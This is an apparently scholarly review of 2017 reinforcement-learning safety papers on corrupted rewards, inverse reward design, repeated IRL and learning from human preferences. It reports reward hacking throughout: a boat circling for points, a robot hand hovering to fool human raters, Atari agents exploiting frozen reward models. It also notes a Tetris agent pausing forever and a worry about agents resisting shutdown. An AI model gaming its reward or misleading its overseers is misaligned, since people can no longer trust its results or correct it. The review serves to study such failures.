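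The tests used simulated people who make exactly the kind of mistake the robot expects. Milli and her co-authors acknowledged that real people are not noisily rational in this sense, and cited Evans and colleagues' work on biased agents as a step towards better models. The check on the first 10 orders can also miss a feature that stays the same throughout them. If all 10 come in the morning, the coffee robot will pass the check and still bring coffee in the evening. Milli and her co-authors recommended that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers make them err on the side of obedience for now.

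## Papers of 2017 on mistaken or incomplete reward functions

Milli and colleagues' robot could do harm because its designers had left a feature off its list. Three less famous papers from 2017 are about mistakes in the reward function itself and what an agent can do when its reward differs from what people want.

### True and observed reward

A well-known example of a faulty reward comes from the video game CoastRunners. Players race boats around a course, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way, not for progress in the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program trained on the score. The program found a lagoon where the boat could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored 20%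 more on average than human players.

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, worked with Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, of DeepMind, on a general description of such failures. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, they gave every state s two rewards between 0 and 1. The true reward Ṙ(s) reflects what the designers want, and the observed reward R̂(s) is what the agent receives. A corruption function C connects them:

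- R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

The function Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged where the signal is accurate. In the boat's lagoon, it turns a true reward of 0 into a high observed one. An MDP with such a function is called a corrupt reward MDP. The definition also covers a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum, and an intelligent agent that seizes control of its own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. Repeated visits don't correct such errors; the robot's sensor, for example, shows the maximum every time it is in the shower.

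### Why some assumption is necessary

Everitt and his co-authors measured an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows everything about its world. Their first theorem is that if any corruption is possible, no agent can guarantee regret below half the worst possible.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards as before. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both. Suppose the robot has ten steps to divide between the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, and baking cakes, where it observes 0. In one world these rewards are accurate, and in the other the shower is worth 0 and baking is worth 1. If the robot spends x steps in the shower, it loses 10 − x in the first world and x in the second.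 One of these losses is at least 5, which is half the worst possible loss of 10.

The theorem is unsurprising, since without any limit on corruption the agent can't learn anything about the true reward from the observed one. Everitt and his co-authors therefore assumed that at most q states are corrupt. They also assumed an easy environment, in which the agent can reach every state and stay there, and good states are common. At least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

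Even then, two natural agents can do almost as badly as possible. The first maximises the observed reward, and ends up in the lagoon or the shower. The second is Bayesian and treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, as a CIRL robot treats human actions. Suppose 100 states have observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and at most two are corrupt. After visiting them all, this agent settles on the state it considers best, perhaps the one with an observed reward of 1. But the agent would see the same rewards if that state were really worth 0.01 and the one with an observed reward of 0.01 were really worth 1, in which case it gets 0.99 less reward than it could at every step forever.

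This is a worst case, and a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior would still do as well as possible on average. The worst case matters, according to the paper, because the corrupt states in its examples are precisely the ones the agent prefers. That argument is persuasive for the boat and the shower robot, which pursue the observed reward, but less so for an agent that can learn to distrust a suspiciously high reward.

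### Feedback from other states

An ordinary reinforcement learner finds out what a state is worth only by being there, so nothing contradicts the faulty sensor in the shower. The first remedy is to let the agent learn about a state from elsewhere, for example by asking someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and his co-authors call this decoupled feedback. They proved that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward in at least one of these ways:

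- from a state that is certainly free of corruption, such as the designers' lab
- from more than 2q different states

The second condition works by majority vote. If at most one state is corrupt, and the shower appears to be worth 1 from inside it but 0 from the kitchen and the hall, the true value must be 0. The proof has the agent explore at random until it has seen enough, so its guarantee is very loose. For a grid of 25 squares with five possible moves, the bound on the average number of steps is about 8 × 10¹⁶, though a real random walk would need far fewer.

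The paper then compares possible sources of feedback. Occasional careful evaluations by a person in the lab could meet the first condition. Stories that convey human values could meet the second, because people can tell them almost anywhere. CIRL is a borderline case, because a person's action mainly reveals the value of states she can soon reach.

Researchers had disagreed about whether a CIRL robot could wirehead, given that it has no incentive to corrupt its own evidence. Everitt and his co-authors constructed an example in which it does the equivalent. The human prefers room 1 to room 2. In room 1 her actions have no effect, so they reveal nothing about her preference. In room 2 she tries to leave, but a sensor fault makes the robot see her trying to stay. Her attempts to leave succeed half the time, which is equally consistent with her trying to stay and failing half the time. If the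 robot considers sensor faults unlikely, it concludes that she prefers room 2 and stays there for good. Everitt and his co-authors accept that this example is more contrived than a broken reward sensor, and that CIRL robots may be less vulnerable for that reason.

Decoupled feedback mainly helps with sensors that fail in particular places. If the person in the lab is wrong about showers, or all the stories share the same prejudice, a majority vote won't correct the error.

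### Random choice among good states

The second remedy, which needs no extra feedback, is to use a "quantilising" agent, an idea Jessica Taylor had proposed at an AAAI workshop in 2016. Such an agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward.

Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt and good states are as common as the paper assumes. With δ = 0.968, at least 32 states qualify, so the agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the corrupt one. Its average true reward is then at least about 0.968 × 0.968 = 0.94. In general, with the best threshold, average regret is at most

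1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²,

where |S| is the number of states. Here this is about 0.06, while the other two agents can lose nearly 1.

Choosing states at random has a different effect from choosing actions at random. If one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt one, an agent that acts at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while a quantilising agent chooses each state with equal probability. Everitt and his co-authors speculate that in the boat race, a quantilising agent would probably have to give up only about 20% of the observed reward to be able to choose from many winning strategies.

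They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares. One, two or four of the squares were goals with a true reward of 0.9, and one was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Empty squares were worth 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. "Softmax" is a version of Q-learning that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimates. The average true rewards were:

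| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt square. The quantilising agent did much better with two or four goals, but the outcome of each run depends on chance. With four goals, it should end up on the corrupt square in one run out of five and earn nothing there.

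The goals show a reward of 0.9 and the empty squares 0.1, so all three thresholds admit the same squares and the choice of δ shouldn't matter. The agent should average 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to this, but with one goal the agent fell far short at the two higher thresholds, and the paper doesn't explain why. The grid also has too few good squares for the regret bound to apply. The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* reports only the four-goal results, which are the most favourable, and refers readers to the longer version for the others.

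Later researchers have also limited how hard an agent pursues a doubtful reward. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) begins with the same boat race and proposes keeping the agent close to a reference behaviour while it pursues the reward.

The long-term motivation is brief but explicit. The conference version warns in its conclusion that reward corruption "may have disastrous consequences for highly intelligent agents", and cites Bostrom. It also notes that highly intelligent IRL agents may be prone to wireheading. These passages are enough for the paper to pass the narrow test, though most of it is also relevant to simpler systems such as cleaning robots.

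Some of the same researchers soon wrote more openly about advanced AI. A year later IJCAI published a survey by Everitt, Lea and Hutter with the long-term subject in its title, *AGI Safety Literature Review*. The abstract of *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) begins with the question of whether people can get "arbitrarily capable" agents to do their bidding.

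### The written reward as evidence

A reward function can also be accurate in the situations its designer had in mind and wrong elsewhere. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagined an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target over dirt paths and grass. She rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive through it.

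The proposed solution is for the robot to treat the written reward function as evidence about the intended one. Alice chose the written function because it led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, so it provides little evidence about how she would value anything that environment didn't contain.

As in the CIRL experiment, a reward is a sum of features multiplied by weights. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w a guess at the weights she intended, and M̃ the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals that a robot collects if it follows w̃ in M̃, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Then w · φ̃ is the reward that her function earns in training if w is what she really wants. The paper assumes that she is more likely to write functions that earn more:

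P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

Here β measures how good she is at designing rewards. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief about the intended weights is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior probability. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function she could have written. Without it, the formula would favour weights that make all behaviour look good.

Z(w) is hard to compute because the robot must solve a planning problem for every term. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first adds up a random sample of the terms. In the second, the robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's function, treats this behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary IRL on those demonstrations.

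The training map contains no lava, so the number of lava squares is 0 in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w). The weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot's belief about it stays the same as its prior. The robot can be confident about grass while remaining uncertain about lava.

### Planning for the worst case

This uncertainty doesn't protect the robot by itself. Suppose each step costs 1, and the robot can take a direct route of 6 steps that crosses one lava square or a detour of 10 steps over dirt. Alice's function gives lava a weight of 0. The robot considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely:

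- Taking the function literally: −6 for the direct route, −10 for the detour
- Averaging over the weights: −6 and −10 again, because the average weight on lava is 0
- Assuming the worst weight: −16 for the direct route, −10 for the detour

Only the robot that plans for the worst case avoids the lava. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it has no human to consult, so it needs a rule that penalises uncertainty.

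Worst-case planning depends on what rewards are measured against, because they are only meaningful in comparison with something. If the designer measures everything relative to one action, that action is worth 0 under every set of weights. A cautious robot then chooses it unless some other action is better under every set it considers. In preliminary tests, measuring rewards relative to typical behaviour in training worked best. Assuming the worst separately at each step also helped, because the robot works with a limited sample of weights, and a single set in that sample is unlikely to contain the worst value for every kind of terrain.

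### The lava experiment

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often a robot entered at least one lava square, and compared their method with a robot that took the written reward literally. There were four versions of the task:

- In the first, the robot could recognise lava, but the training maps gave no evidence about its weight.
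- In the second, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
- In the third, the robot had no feature for lava. It saw 50 numbers for each square, and a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target turned them into a reward.
- In the fourth, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the labels.

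The graphs show that the robot using the new method entered lava less often than the literal robot. With two sensors, it headed for a target that both sensors recognised, because a reward based on either one would have worked equally well in training. The third version gave much the same results as the first two, even though nobody had told the robot that lava was a separate kind of terrain. The fourth version was much harder for every method, because a map contains many lava squares and the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one of them as a target.

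This is good evidence that the method works in small, artificial worlds. But the researchers compared it with a robot that has no caution at all. A simpler robot that avoids anything unlike its training data might also have stayed out of the lava, but they didn't test one. The experiment also had no human participants, and in the first two versions the researchers picked the written reward function at random.

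"Inverse Reward Design" acknowledges that the robot would avoid a pot of gold as firmly as lava if neither had appeared in training, and it expects that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. The method also requires the right features. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no set of weights on them would express what Alice, the designer, wants.

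The NIPS page lists *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) as an oral presentation. The abstract there gives a more everyday example, a car that learned on clean roads and drives too fast in snow. The paper mentions the long term only in the last sentence of its discussion, which goes beyond the "short term" to the "general study of the value alignment problem". Elsewhere it describes value alignment simply as letting designers or users communicate their goals. It fails the narrow test because it doesn't mention superintelligence or loss of control, although three earlier papers from the same research group had passed.

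### A limit on surprises

Alice's robot has to guess what she would think of lava. In the third paper, a person corrects the agent when it goes wrong, and the question is how many corrections it will need. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that works for the same person on one task after another. The reward in each task has two parts:

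- Y = θ* + R

The agent knows R, the reward for the task at hand, but only the person knows θ*, which represents what she cares about in every task, such as health, money and obeying the law. For example, R might reward a car for parallel parking. Without θ*, the car might park perfectly but box in the neighbouring cars.

If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find θ* quickly. Suppose θ* lies between −1 and 1 in every state, and the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0. The agent first sets R to 0. If she stays, θ* is at least 0 in that state. The agent then sets R to −0.5 there. If she then leaves, θ* is between 0 and 0.5. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values in all states at once, so seven are enough to estimate every value to within 0.01, however many states there are.

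This also resolves most of the ambiguity of IRL in the corridor. Because the task rewards are known, they show how much reward the person would give up to be in one state rather than another. The agent can't determine only whether the same constant has been added to every state's reward, and this never affects which policy is best.

Usually the agent can't choose its tasks, so Amin and colleagues also let an adversary choose them. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates what she would have done. For any sequence of tasks, the number of surprises is at most

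2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

where d is the number of unknown values in θ*. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065, even over a billion tasks.

The proof uses a region of possible values for θ* that shrinks with each surprise. The region is an ellipsoid (a stretched ball), and the agent acts as if θ* were at its centre. When a surprise occurs, the person's policy is better than the agent's under θ* but not under the centre. The agent can therefore cut the region through the centre, discard the half that doesn't contain θ*, and draw the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. With d = 10, every surprise shrinks the volume by at least 4.4%. The surprises must eventually stop, because a small region around θ* always remains and the volume can't shrink below it.

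The agent may never learn θ* itself. If it gets the same task every day, it can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, but it learns nothing more about θ*. Amin and colleagues also proved that on some sequences of tasks, any agent must make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d × log(1/ε), so no method could avoid the dependence on d.

The bound is incomplete as a safety guarantee because it limits the number of surprises but not how harmful each one is. This matters less in the basic setting, where the person can reject a bad policy before the agent carries it out. But Amin and colleagues also analysed a more practical version in which the person watches the agent act and takes over from the state where it made the mistake. By then, an agent driving a car may already have hit someone, which would count as one surprise, the same as parking badly.

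The person also has to judge and demonstrate correctly, unlike the people in Evans and colleagues' work. According to the paper, a bad policy that she fails to notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but not for harm that she can't see. The paper includes no experiments.

Amin and colleagues mention AI safety in their introduction as one of several reasons for interest in their results. They cite Bostrom and others on badly specified rewards, and remark that such articles mostly discuss "broad ethical concerns and possible research directions", whereas their own paper offers algorithms. They don't discuss machines more capable than people, so this paper fails the narrow test too.

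## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences at NIPS 2017

Amin and colleagues' agent learns from a person who can show it what it should have done, but for many tasks nobody can do this. A person can't demonstrate a one-legged robot's backflip, for example, but can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents from such judgements alone in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better clip in each pair, and the agents had no access to the true reward.

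The paper, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, appeared at NIPS in Long Beach, California, in December 2017. The experiments on CIRL, obedience and lava had all used simulated humans. In this paper, paid contractors who didn't know the method did much of the teaching, and some agents learned from raw video game images.

"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" narrowly fails the test for "first" by the standard that excluded "Inverse Reward Design" and Amin and colleagues' paper, because it doesn't mention loss of control or machines more capable than people. Its introduction does cite Bostrom and Russell for "recent concerns about misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", and it ends with the hope that "powerful RL systems" will one day serve complex human values. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), mentions "long-term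 AI safety", but reviewers didn't have to judge the announcement.

### Three processes at once

The method trains two neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that training tunes to fit examples. One is the agent's policy. The other is the reward model, r̂, which gives a predicted reward for an observation and an action. Three processes run at the same time:

- The policy acts in the game or simulation, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
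- The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. She can choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell".
- The program adjusts the reward model to fit her answers, leaving out every "can't tell".

The reward model keeps changing, so the rewards used to train the policy change too. Christiano and his co-authors therefore used policy gradient methods, which had already worked in such conditions.

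People make many of the comparisons early in training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show an untrained policy acting at random. The rate of comparisons then falls to half its initial level after two million frames and a third after four million. Some comparisons have to wait because the agent reaches new situations as it improves.

### From choices to rewards

Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of the first clip, and R₂ the same sum for the second. The probability that the person prefers the first clip is

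P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. If the predicted rewards are 3 and 2, the formula gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or a 73% chance that the first option is preferred. The noisily rational human in the off-switch game follows the same curve.

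People sometimes press the wrong key however easy the choice is, but the formula implies that they almost never make a mistake when one clip is far better. Christiano and his co-authors therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50% = 71%.

Training looks for the reward model with the smallest loss, which adds up over all comparisons:

loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ(1) log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ(2) log P(2 ≻ 1)]

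Here μ(1) is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if she chose the second, μ(2) is the reverse, and both are one half for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if she chooses the first clip, as the model expects, and 1.23 if she chooses the second. To reduce the total loss, training raises the predicted rewards in clips that people chose and lowers them in clips that they rejected. The 10% assumption also reduces the effect of mistakes. If the two clips' total predicted rewards differ by 10 and she presses the wrong key, the loss is about 3, but it would be 10 without the assumption.

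As in Amin and colleagues' work, the answers can't reveal a constant added to every reward. The program shifts the predictions to average zero and rescales them.

### Three reward models and a rule for choosing questions

A few hundred comparisons are very little data for a neural network, which can easily memorise them without learning what the chosen clips have in common. The main safeguard is an ensemble of three reward models. Each trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. The program puts the three models' predictions on a common scale and averages them to get the agent's reward.

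Each model also has a validation set, made up of the 1/e (about 37%) of comparisons that it doesn't train on. A penalty on large weights keeps the network simple, and the program adjusts this penalty so that the model's loss is 10% to 50% higher on the validation set than on the comparisons it trains on. A larger gap suggests that the model is memorising its training data.

The ensemble also helps choose which pairs of clips to show a person. For every pair needed, the program draws ten candidates, then keeps the pairs on which the three models' predictions vary most. If the models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that the person prefers the left clip, the person's answer will show that at least one model is wrong. If all three predict 50%, the clips may just be equally good.

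Christiano and his co-authors called this rule "a crude approximation", and in some of their own tests it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Several of them later worked on a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which went back to choosing pairs at random because the ensemble brought no improvement and slowed the training of the reward model.

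### Eight simulated robots

The first experiments used eight standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The robots included a one-legged hopper, a swimmer, an ant and an arm that had to reach a dot. People made 700 comparisons for each task, each taking three to five seconds. Contractors made the comparisons for six tasks, and one author made them for the other two because time was short.

The researchers first removed some hints from the tasks. Normally a run ends when the robot falls over, so an agent can learn that falling matters even if it sees no reward. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. They also dropped a penalty for large joint forces, which nobody can see in a clip.

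"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" compared agents trained on human answers with agents trained on synthetic answers and agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The synthetic answers came from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although their progress was less steady. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task.

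On the ant task, people did clearly better than the program. The researchers had told the contractors to look first at whether the robot was standing upright, and this turned out to be useful reward shaping, which means rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. The standard reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but it didn't help as much. The contractors' judgement therefore explains only part of this success, and the same is true of the other tasks. For the hopper, the researchers told contractors to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. So the experiment tested whether people can pass on a goal that somebody has already put into words.

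With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. This is odd, because the synthetic answers contain no information that isn't in the true reward. Christiano and his colleagues suggested that the reward model had learned to reward whatever usually comes before success, which makes learning easier. In the conference version, they added two other possible explanations: a change in the relative size of the rewards and the way the training encouraged exploration. They didn't test which explanation is right.

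### Seven Atari games

The Atari games were harder. The agents saw only the screen, with a black patch over the score so that they couldn't read their reward. Contractors played each game for five minutes and then compared clips. Each agent learned from 5,500 human comparisons, or about five hours of work. The paper lists runs with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic comparisons, apparently by mistake, since those are the figures for the robots and the results section includes a figure of 3,300.

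With synthetic answers, the results fell into three groups:

- In BeamRider and Pong, the agents matched or came close to agents trained on the score, even with only 3,300 comparisons.
- In Seaquest and Q*bert, they eventually came close but learned more slowly.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout, they never caught up. They still improved a good deal, often passing the first level of Space Invaders and scoring 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough comparisons.

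In most games, human answers worked as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. The paper suggests that human answers did worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, and worked at an uneven pace, so that too many answers came from the same stage of training. In Q*bert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), named Q*bert and Breakout as games where the system "failed to work at all".

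Human feedback did best in Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes, so it can learn little from the score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their feedback beat one that used the same learning algorithm with the real score. But DQN, another standard method, did about as well using the real score.

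The Enduro contractors were in effect teaching, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had predicted experienced users would. But the reward model is trained as if each choice shows what the person wants, so it can't distinguish a hint from a goal. Ibarz and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained agents on nine games with both comparisons and demonstrations. Their annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This produced "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating something useless. Agents trained with human answers did better than those trained with synthetic ones only in Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

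The results with human answers in the 2017 paper come from a single run per task, while the other curves average three runs per game and five per robot task. A small difference between human and synthetic answers on any one task may be due to chance. The overall pattern is more reliable because it covers fifteen tasks.

### The cost of human feedback

A game agent trained for 50 million steps. The people who taught it saw 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 steps, about half a percent of its experience. A person giving a reward at every step would have to watch all 50 million steps.

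Christiano and his co-authors estimated that a day of computing for one game cost about $25 and that five hours of work at the US minimum wage cost about $36. They concluded that there was already little to gain from cutting the number of comparisons much further. But Ibarz and colleagues called comparisons an inefficient way to get information from people, at only a few hundred bits per hour. They started with demonstrations, which typically halved the human time needed for the same performance but aren't available for a backflip.

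### Backflips and other new goals

The games and standard robot tasks have a true reward, which the researchers needed for checking the results. The method is meant for goals that have none, and they tried three:

- The hopper learned to do one backflip after another and land upright each time, from 900 comparisons.
- The cheetah robot learned to move forward on one leg, from 800 comparisons.
- In Enduro, the agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons. It managed this for a substantial part of the game, but changes in the background confused it.

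Each robot took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI, the hopper trained on about 70 hours of simulated experience. Its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. The function worked, but they found the resulting backflip much less elegant than the one learned from human feedback.

The authors gave all the feedback for these three behaviours themselves, so this part of the paper doesn't show that untrained people could do the same. The paper supports its results with videos and a short description of each, but gives no success rates. A later reproduction, published as code under the title *learning from human preferences*, provides some outside support because it also used human comparisons to train an Enduro agent to stay beside other cars.

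OpenAI described a failure that isn't in the paper. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover in front of it, so that it appeared from the camera's angle to be holding it. This fooled the people comparing the clips, and the reward model learned from their answers that this was good behaviour. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the observed reward was corrupt, and more comparisons from the same camera would have made the problem worse. The researchers could solve it only because somebody had noticed it. They added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

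### Feedback that stops too early

To find out which parts of the method matter, Christiano and his co-authors changed one at a time, using synthetic answers throughout. The most revealing change was to collect all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern endlessly.

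An untrained player loses nearly every point, so early clips probably show very few won points. A reward model can learn from them that missing the ball is bad without learning that scoring is good. Later the agent gets into long rallies, which no one has judged. Leike and colleagues explained that the model may overestimate the value of these rallies, and the agent then learns to seek out the situations where the model is wrong. If people are still judging clips, some clips will show the endless rally, and the new judgments will correct the model.

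Ibarz and colleagues ran a harder test of this. They took reward models from successful runs, stopped all further feedback, and trained new agents on them from scratch. The finished reward models didn't help significantly in any game, though they should have made the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agents did much worse, because they found loopholes that raised their predicted reward while their real score collapsed. When feedback continued, the researchers saw only temporary drops of this kind. This is good evidence that continuing feedback prevents reward hacking in Atari games, where a person can see from a short clip what has gone wrong. It provides little evidence about tricks that people can't see, such as the robot hand's.

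The researchers also tried comparing single frames instead of clips in the robot tasks, and the agents learned much less from each comparison. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a short clip. The researchers therefore chose roughly the shortest clips for which the time people spent on each one still grew in proportion to its length.

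The researchers also tried replacing comparisons with exact scores, by training the reward model on the true total reward for each clip. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, probably because the totals vary so widely in size that they are hard to predict. Neither method was consistently better in the games, but there the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign. Scores given by real people would have worked less well, since the researchers had found that people give consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent scores.

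### What was new

Researchers had been training agents from comparisons for years before 2017. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), an agent demonstrated one complete attempt at a time, and an expert ranked it against the best so far. The agent used the rankings to estimate what the expert valued, and picked its next attempt to be promising and informative. About 15 rankings were enough for it to learn to drive an underpowered car up a hill, and to choose drug doses in a simulated cancer treatment. *APRIL* suggested, as future work, that the expert could judge fragments of an attempt.

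*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, a 2012 NIPS paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, had already used short fragments. Its program sampled policies from its current probability distribution over policies and looked for situations where two of them would behave differently, much as the 2017 method looks for disagreement within its ensemble. In the car task, a more selective version of this method did as well with 50 questions as random selection did with more than 500.

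The closest predecessor was *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, AAAI 2016). Its method repeated four steps: estimate the expert's utility function from her preferences, improve the policy, collect new attempts, and ask for new preferences. This is the same loop as in the 2017 paper, except that the steps ran one after another. The method also needed no model of how the world works.

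| Paper | What the expert compared | Who answered | What the program learned | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues | Whole attempts | A program | A linear utility function | About 15 |
| Wilson and colleagues | Short runs from the same starting point | A program | The expert's target policy | 50 in the car task |
| Wirth and colleagues | Whole attempts | A program | A linear utility function | About 15 to 40 |
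| Christiano and colleagues | Clips of 1 to 2 seconds | People and a program | A neural network | 700 to 5,500 with people |

Wirth, Akrour and colleagues also raised the concern about faulty rewards in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017). They listed reward hacking first among four reasons for using preferences, and gave the example of a cleaning robot that covers up the dirt so that its camera can't see it.

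Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged most of this. They wrote that they followed "the same basic approach" as Akrour's group and took their way of asking questions largely from Wilson's. In the longer version of the paper, they described their method as a special case of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. They were less exact in calling the features in Akrour's work hand-coded, since *APRIL* built its features automatically by grouping similar sensor and motor readings.

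Christiano and his co-authors claimed that the scale of their work was new. The earlier programs learned a weighted sum of features or a simple policy, for tasks such as balancing a pole or a bicycle. The 2017 agents learned from screen images or controlled robots with many joints, and a network had to learn what mattered in a clip. This took far more comparisons, but each one was quick because the clips were short. The team estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human time.

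Two of the three referees, whose reports are on the NIPS page for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), thought the paper was too small a step from earlier work. They had a point about the algorithm, since the loop, the use of short clips and the search for disagreement had all been published by 2016. But the experiments went further than those in the three earlier papers, none of which used answers from real people or showed that a few hours of untrained people's time would be enough to train a deep network to play a video game.

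## How the papers were presented and what reviewers wrote

None of the preferences paper's three referees mentioned its lines on misaligned goals, though two of them thought the paper too small a step from earlier work. Referees of the other safety papers at NIPS also wrote almost nothing about misaligned goals. The way the authors introduced their work partly explains this.

### Long-term risk in the introductions

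Referees couldn't see authors' names, so they couldn't guess from the name of an institute why somebody had written a paper. They had to go by the text. The four best-known papers differ a good deal in how much of it concerns long-term risk:

| Paper | Long-term risk | Everyday cases | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Armstrong | Two sentences at the end of the introduction | A warehouse robot | Convergence proofs |
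| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on CIRL | Four sentences, at the start and end of the paper | Self-driving cars, personal assistants, making coffee | A cooperative game and its reduction to a POMDP |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | The first nine sentences | A self-driving car with a toddler on board | A result about the value of information |
| Christiano and colleagues | Two sentences in the second paragraph | Robots that clean a table or scramble an egg | Scores on standard benchmarks |

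Orseau and Armstrong begin with the difficulty of writing reward functions, and mention a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. They then describe the warehouse robot and list their contributions, and only then mention a "superintelligent" agent that might resist being shut down. They put the word in quotation marks and attribute the worry to "some people". Their theorem serves as a counterexample to this worry, so a referee who found the worry far-fetched had little to disagree with.

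The paper later adds a purely technical reason for the theorem, which is to avoid the strong assumptions that Q-learning and Sarsa need. The conclusion returns to ordinary robots that misbehave or get into delicate situations.

The proofs use standard learning theory, so a referee could check them without having any opinion about superintelligence. For Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong show that the averaged update is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the largest error in the table by a fixed proportion. With a discount factor of 0.9, that proportion is at least a tenth, apart from a disturbance that fades with time. In their last proof, they also correct a minor mistake in a lemma by Lattimore and Hutter.

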